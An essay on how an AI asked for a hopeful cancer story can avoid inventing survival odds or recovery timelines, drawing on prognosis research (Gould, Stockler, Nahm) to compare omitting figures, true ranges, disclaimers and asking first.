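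Researchers should generate the stories before asking the model for a prognosis, so that the direct question can ask for the same measure the story uses. If a story gives five-year survival, the question should ask for five-year survival too, because a median survival time would not be comparable. If the story contains no figure, the researchers can ask for five-year survival by default.

Varying the story request would show what leads a model to include numbers. The user could ask for the doctor to mention the odds, or state wrongly that most patients are cured. A request for a sad story would be especially informative, because if a model writes "seven in ten" in the hopeful story and "one in ten" in the sad one for the same patient, the number depends on the story's mood and not on the disease. The researchers could also ask the model after each story whether the doctor's figure was true.

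Two people who don't know which model wrote each story would record every survival figure and recovery timeline. For each one, they would note which character gives it, whether the story marks it as unreliable, and whether the user asked for it. They should count requested figures separately and include stories without any figures in the results, to show how common the problem is.

Checking the figures would take the most care. Cancer registries can supply survival rates by type and stage, but often not by drug, and five-year rates describe patients who started treatment years ago. If a story names a recent drug, the researchers would need to check its figures against clinical trials of that drug. They would also need to check recovery timelines against trial data on how soon tumours shrink. They should call a figure false only if it falls outside the range that the registries and trials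 support, and they should apply the same test to the models' direct answers.

Forty hopeful stories for each of ten diseases would give 400 per model. If a tenth of them contained a figure, the margin of error on that share would be about three percentage points. But there would be only about 40 figures to check, too few to compare diseases, so a full audit would need more stories. Producing them would be cheap, though expert checking would cost more. Russell and colleagues paid about $2,800 for more than 51,000 stories, most of them probably far longer than a patient would want. Auditors should also record the model versions and dates, and repeat the audit as new models come out.

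If the figures were too high in the stories but about right in the direct answers, a lack of knowledge would not explain the error. If they were too high in both, patients would still get wrong answers to direct questions even after the figures were removed from stories. If the stories rarely contained figures, Rosa's doctor would be an unusual case, and researchers would do better to study how readers interpret Rosa's recovery.

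## How a hopeful story can be written without a false figure

Rosa can recover without her doctor quoting false odds. The model can leave figures out, use a true figure, add a note outside the story, or first ask the woman what she wants to know. No study has compared these options in consoling stories, so most of the evidence comes from cancer clinics and some comes from advertising.

### Leaving figures out

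Rosa's doctor could pull his chair round to her side of the desk and say, "I'd like to start on Monday. What are you planting this year?" instead of telling her that seven in ten people on the treatment are alive after five years. Later, when the treatment has worked, he could look at the new scan for longer than he needs to and say, "I don't see this very often."

The story still includes the recovery the woman asked for, and it contains no claim about her drug that her oncologist would have to correct. Writing it doesn't require survival data or a guess about whether she wants to hear any, and a sizeable minority of patients prefer not to know.

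Rosa still takes the woman's drug and gets well, so the woman may conclude that people usually do. The doctor's remark about the scan should make this less likely, because it suggests that Rosa is unusual, though not how unusual. Some readers will find even that too much. A model could drop the remark for someone who has said she doesn't want to think about her chances, but she would then be more likely to assume that people usually recover. Nobody has measured how many readers take a recovery like Rosa's as typical.

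A story without figures also leaves out information that most patients would like to have. A patient can ask for it outside the story, but she may not realise that the true figures contain anything hopeful.

### What a median leaves out

A median survival of 12 months means that half of patients live longer than a year, so it isn't a forecast of death in a year. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould explains this in *The Median Isn't the Message* (reprinted in 2013). In July 1982 he learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer. His doctor told him that the medical literature contained nothing worth reading. He understood why when he read at Harvard's medical library that the disease was incurable, with a median survival of eight months.

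A median survival of eight months means that half the patients live longer than eight months after diagnosis, but Gould thought most people would take it to mean they would probably be dead by then. Survival times are much more spread out in the longer-lived half, because those patients may live for years while the others all die within eight months. Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed because it has a long tail on the side of longer survival.

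Gould then asked which half he was likely to be in. He was young, doctors had found the disease fairly early, and he would get excellent care. He was also starting an experimental treatment, and the published figures covered only patients on conventional treatments. He lived for almost 20 more years and died of lung cancer, according to India Environment Portal's *Contending with Darwin* (2002).

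The essay shares a weakness with Rosa's story in that its hero survives. Gould had better reasons than most patients to expect a place in the tail, and readers without those reasons may still identify with him. He also writes that people with a positive attitude tend to live longer, but gives no data. His point about the median doesn't depend on his survival or on that claim. In *The median isn't the message*, Kirkebøen (2019) turns the point into advice for doctors, who can give newly diagnosed patients realistic hope by explaining how widely and unevenly survival varies.

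*Psychological impact of exceptional response in people with advanced cancer* reports interviews with 20 people who had lived, on average, about eight times as long as expected. Uncertainty was still one of the main themes. A realistic story might show Rosa digging her garden four years on and still dreading her next scan.

### The arithmetic of a 12-month median

Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, followed 102 people in Sydney who had just been referred to an oncologist with an incurable cancer. Their median survival was 12 months, like that of the woman in the example. The pattern of their deaths was quite close to what you would see if the risk of dying stayed the same from month to month.

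Under that assumption, the number of survivors halves every 12 months, so the share alive after *t* months is 0.5 to the power of *t*/12. A tenth of the patients have died by about 1.8 months, a quarter by about 5 months and three quarters by 24 months, so half die between about 5 and 24 months. One in ten live beyond about 40 months, and about 3 percent are alive after five years, as in the earlier illustration.

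By the same formula, the median would have to be about 117 months, or nearly ten years, for 70 percent to be alive after 60 months, as Rosa's doctor implies.

| Share of patients who have died | Constant risk, 12-month median | Rule of thumb of Stockler and colleagues | Constant risk, "seven in ten" at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1.8 months | 2 months | 1.5 years |
| A quarter | 5 months | 6 months | 4 years |
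| Half | 12 months | 12 months | 9.7 years |
| Three quarters | 24 months | 24 months | 19 years |
| Nine in ten | 40 months | 36 to 48 months | 32 years |

A doctor can use the rule of thumb instead of the formula. About half of patients live between half and double the median survival time, the tenth with the shortest survival live at most a sixth of it, and the tenth with the longest survival live at least three to four times the median.

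Stockler and colleagues were surprised that a constant risk fitted their patients so well, and they don't expect it to fit every group. Among very similar patients, deaths tend to cluster around the median. In a mixed group, the frailest die early and the survivors' risk then falls. Gould is an extreme case in which the assumption fails. With a median of eight months and a constant risk, a patient diagnosed in July 1982 would have had roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of living until May 2002, as he did. So his risk probably started below average, and it must have fallen a great deal as the years passed.

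Survival with newer treatments can also depart from this pattern. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* (Smith-Uffen, Park and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 trials of treatments for this skin cancer. In groups whose first treatment was a single immunotherapy drug, which helps the immune system attack the cancer, median survival averaged 36.5 months. If the risk of death were constant, a tenth of these patients would have died by 5.5 months and 32 percent would have been alive after five years. In the trials, a tenth had died sooner, by about 4.4 months, yet more were alive after five years, 43 percent in the two groups with long enough follow-up. For immunotherapy in melanoma, Smith-Uffen and colleagues suggest giving the percentages of patients alive after one, two and five years instead of multiples of the median.

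### How accurate the ranges are and how patients take them

To test the ranges, Stockler and colleagues asked the oncologists to estimate, for each of the 102 patients, how long 90, 50 and 10 percent of similar people would live. These estimates served as the worst case, the prediction and the best case. Ten percent of the patients died sooner than their worst case, half lived at least as long as predicted, and 17 percent outlived their best case.

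The oncologists' single-number predictions were poor for individual patients. Only 29 percent were within a third of the patient's actual survival, and one patient in twenty died within a month of the predicted time. But 61 percent lived between half and double their prediction, so a range described their prospects much better than a single number. The oncologists gave estimates for only half of the eligible patients, probably the more straightforward cases, so their accuracy may look better than it was.

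Belinda Kiely, an Australian oncologist who worked on several later studies of these ranges, describes how patients want to use them. In ecancer's *Giving breast cancer patients an average survival time*, she mentions women who wonder whether to cancel a holiday or sell their house, and whether they will be at a daughter's wedding. An estimate of "about a year" doesn't much help a woman whose daughter's wedding is 18 months away. If she knows that a quarter of patients live two years or longer, she can hope to be there and also ask her daughter to consider an earlier date.

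*Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022) reports how Kiely and her colleagues tried the ranges with 222 people with incurable cancer who wanted numerical estimates of their life expectancy. Their oncologists estimated the median survival time for similar patients, and a web-based tool turned it into three ranges. For a median of 12 months, the worst case was less than 3 months, the most likely case 6 to 24 months, and the best case 3 years or more. Of the patients, 7 percent died within their worst-case range, 51 percent died within the most likely range, 13 percent lived into the best-case range, and the rest fell into the gaps between the ranges.

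Of those who answered a questionnaire, 91 percent found the explanation helpful and 56 percent said it gave them hope. It also upset 41 percent and made 30 percent worried or anxious, which means many people must have found it both helpful and upsetting. Nearly a third said the news was better than they had expected, and 23 percent said it was worse.

The study by Nahm and colleagues is the best evidence that true figures can convey hope, but it had no comparison group. All the patients had wanted numbers, and about a third of them never returned a questionnaire. Nahm and colleagues also cite their earlier survey of 505 people with experience of cancer, in which 88 percent preferred three scenarios and 5 percent preferred a median alone. The Dutch video experiment by van der Velden and colleagues was less encouraging, since adding best and worst cases changed neither what viewers expected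 nor what they chose.

### A true figure in Rosa's story

With a true range, the doctor could instead say, "About half the people who start this drug live between six months and two years. Some have less time. About one in ten live three years or longer, and I can't tell you today whether you'll be one of them." Rosa asks what the people who live that long are like, and he tells her that one of them brings him leeks.

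This gives the woman information she can use to decide about chemotherapy. Many patients also want it. The figure that most interested the Australian patients surveyed by Hagerty and colleagues was the longest survival with treatment. The story can then show Rosa in her garden in the fourth spring without contradicting her doctor. A cure would be much rarer than one in ten, and the story shouldn't suggest otherwise.

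The doctor has to mention the people who have less time. If he spoke only of the one in ten, the woman could come away far too hopeful about her chances, even though every word was true. But if he mentions the others, she learns from a story she asked for as comfort that she may have less than six months to live. If she didn't want to know, this is worse than the invented figure in one respect, because she can't unlearn it.

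The range may also be wrong for her. Gould's eight months described patients on conventional treatment, and the woman may be older than the patients in her drug's trials, or already on a second treatment. The melanoma trials show that even the method for calculating a range can fail when the treatment changes. A model asked for a story often has only her diagnosis and the name of the drug, and even a recent model's survival estimates for individual patients can be off by years. Without a reliable source, the model would be inventing a more plausible figure. The safest figure is one that her own oncologist has given her and that she has asked the model to use.

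### A note outside the story

A model could leave the story unchanged and add a note below it: "Rosa and her doctor are invented, and so is his figure of seven in ten. That figure doesn't describe your drug. Your oncologist can tell you what is known about it, if you'd like to hear." The note keeps real medicine out of the story, but general warnings did little good in experiments on fiction, and a specific one like this is untested.

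Research on advertising suggests that notes are weak even when readers see them. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, tested advertisements in which customers described their success with a product. Some carried the words "Results not typical", and others a stronger note that readers were unlikely to have similar results. Neither note was enough to stop people from taking the success stories as typical. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2008) describes two studies on the subject. In one, customers claimed specific numerical results, as Rosa's doctor does.

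Those customers appeared to be real, but the woman knows Rosa isn't, so a note may work better for her. The agency also didn't rule out that a strong note could succeed in a particular advertisement. But it warns advertisers that unusual results may mislead unless the advertisement also says what people can generally expect. Following that advice in Rosa's story would mean giving the true survival rate in the note, and a woman who didn't want that rate in the story won't want it there either.

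A note after the story also comes at a bad moment, because the woman goes straight from reading about Rosa among her vegetables to reading about survival rates. Putting the note first would avoid this, but she would then read the doctor's line knowing it was false, and it could hardly comfort her. If she prints the story for her husband, the note may not be printed with it. Leaving out the false figure is simpler than writing it and then correcting it. A short note makes more sense under a story without figures, as an offer to talk about her treatment.

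### Asking first

Doctors face the same uncertainty about what a patient wants to hear, and the usual advice is to ask. Most of the patients and parents in *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists* wanted the doctor to find out what they wished to hear before disclosing a prognosis, though some disagreed because they trusted doctors to tell them what they needed to know. Older people with kidney disease gave similar advice in *Navigating prognostic uncertainty with H.O.P.E*. After their survey of Dutch cancer patients, van der Velden and colleagues urged doctors to ask explicitly, and more than once.

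The question itself may frighten her. *Talking with terminally ill patients and their caregivers about death* (2004) offers some reassurance. It reports interviews about death and dying with 988 Americans who had an estimated six months or less to live. Afterwards, 1.9 percent of the patients reported a great deal of stress from the interview and 88.7 percent reported little or none. But these patients had agreed to be interviewed about death, and the 13 percent of eligible patients who weren't interviewed may have been the ones it would have upset most. The woman has asked for a cheerful story. If the model replies by asking whether she wants to know her chances of survival, she may well guess that they are bad.

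The wording can reduce this risk. Macmillan Cancer Support's *Asking about how long you might live* tells patients that they may or may not want an idea of how long they have, and that they may never ask. A model could take a similar tone and write, "I'll keep medical numbers out of this unless you'd like some real ones," and then go straight on to the story. If she ignores the offer, she gets the version without figures.

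If she does want real figures, the model still has to give the kind she wants. Stockler and colleagues distinguish between rough spans such as "months to years", actual lengths of time, and the chance of living for a given time. Some patients will want a rough span and be distressed by the odds.

For most requests, the best choice is therefore to leave figures out and mention briefly that real ones are available. When a request is ambiguous, a direct question is worth the interruption. For example, if the woman asks for a story that is "hopeful but realistic", she might want a doctor who gives true odds, or just believable details of hospital life.

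### Recovery timelines

A false survival figure mainly makes a reader too hopeful, but a false recovery timeline can also make her despair too early, so Rosa's clear scans in the sixth week need separate attention. If the woman's own scans aren't clear by her sixth week, she may decide that the drug has failed and want to stop, even though her oncologist is pleased that the tumours have stopped growing.

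A true timeline is harder to supply than a true survival range. Survival figures don't show when tumours shrink, and for many people with an incurable cancer the scans never come back clear. The doctor could truthfully give Rosa more modest good news: "Nothing has grown since last time. That's what I was hoping for." This is hopeful, and a patient on the same drug might really hear it, but it isn't the recovery the woman asked for.

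If Rosa is to recover, the story can show time passing without counting weeks: "By the time the beans were up, she could walk to the end of the garden without stopping." A gardener could work out roughly how long that took, but not how quickly the drug works. The clear scan can come later, on an unspecified date.

### When the figure comes back in a question

Suppose the woman read the version with the invented figure, and a week later asks the same model whether the side effects are worth it, "since seven in ten people are alive after five years". She is now using the number to make a real decision. A reply that dealt only with the side effects would leave the number uncorrected, and she could reasonably take the model's silence as agreement.

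Models have been bad at noticing false premises. In the April 2025 version of *Cancer-Myth*, no model fully corrected more than 30 percent of the false beliefs that researchers had built into patients' questions. Current models may do better.

The model should correct the figure before it answers the rest of the question. It could say, "I made that number up for the story, and it's much too hopeful, so please don't use it to decide. I can explain what's known about how much this treatment helps, in as much or as little detail as you like, and your oncologist can tell you how it applies to you."

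The woman learns from this reply that her odds are worse than she thought, but it doesn't force the odds themselves on her, since she may not want to know them. If she learned only that the figure was invented, she might still assume, because of anchoring, that the truth was near 70 percent, and that could change her answer. A patient quoted in *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer* might have continued chemotherapy for "an 80% chance" that it would work, but not without knowing the chances. Someone with a slightly lower threshold would accept the treatment because of the figure Rosa's doctor gives.

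She might ask about the figure in a new conversation, where the model doesn't have the story and can't trace the figure to it. The model can still check whether seven in ten is plausible for her cancer, its stage and her drug, and ask where she read it. She might also write in her seventh week, again in a new conversation, that her scan isn't clear and ask whether she should stop treatment. The model should tell her that there is no general rule that scans must be clear by the sixth week, and that she should ask her oncologist what the scan shows before she changes anything.
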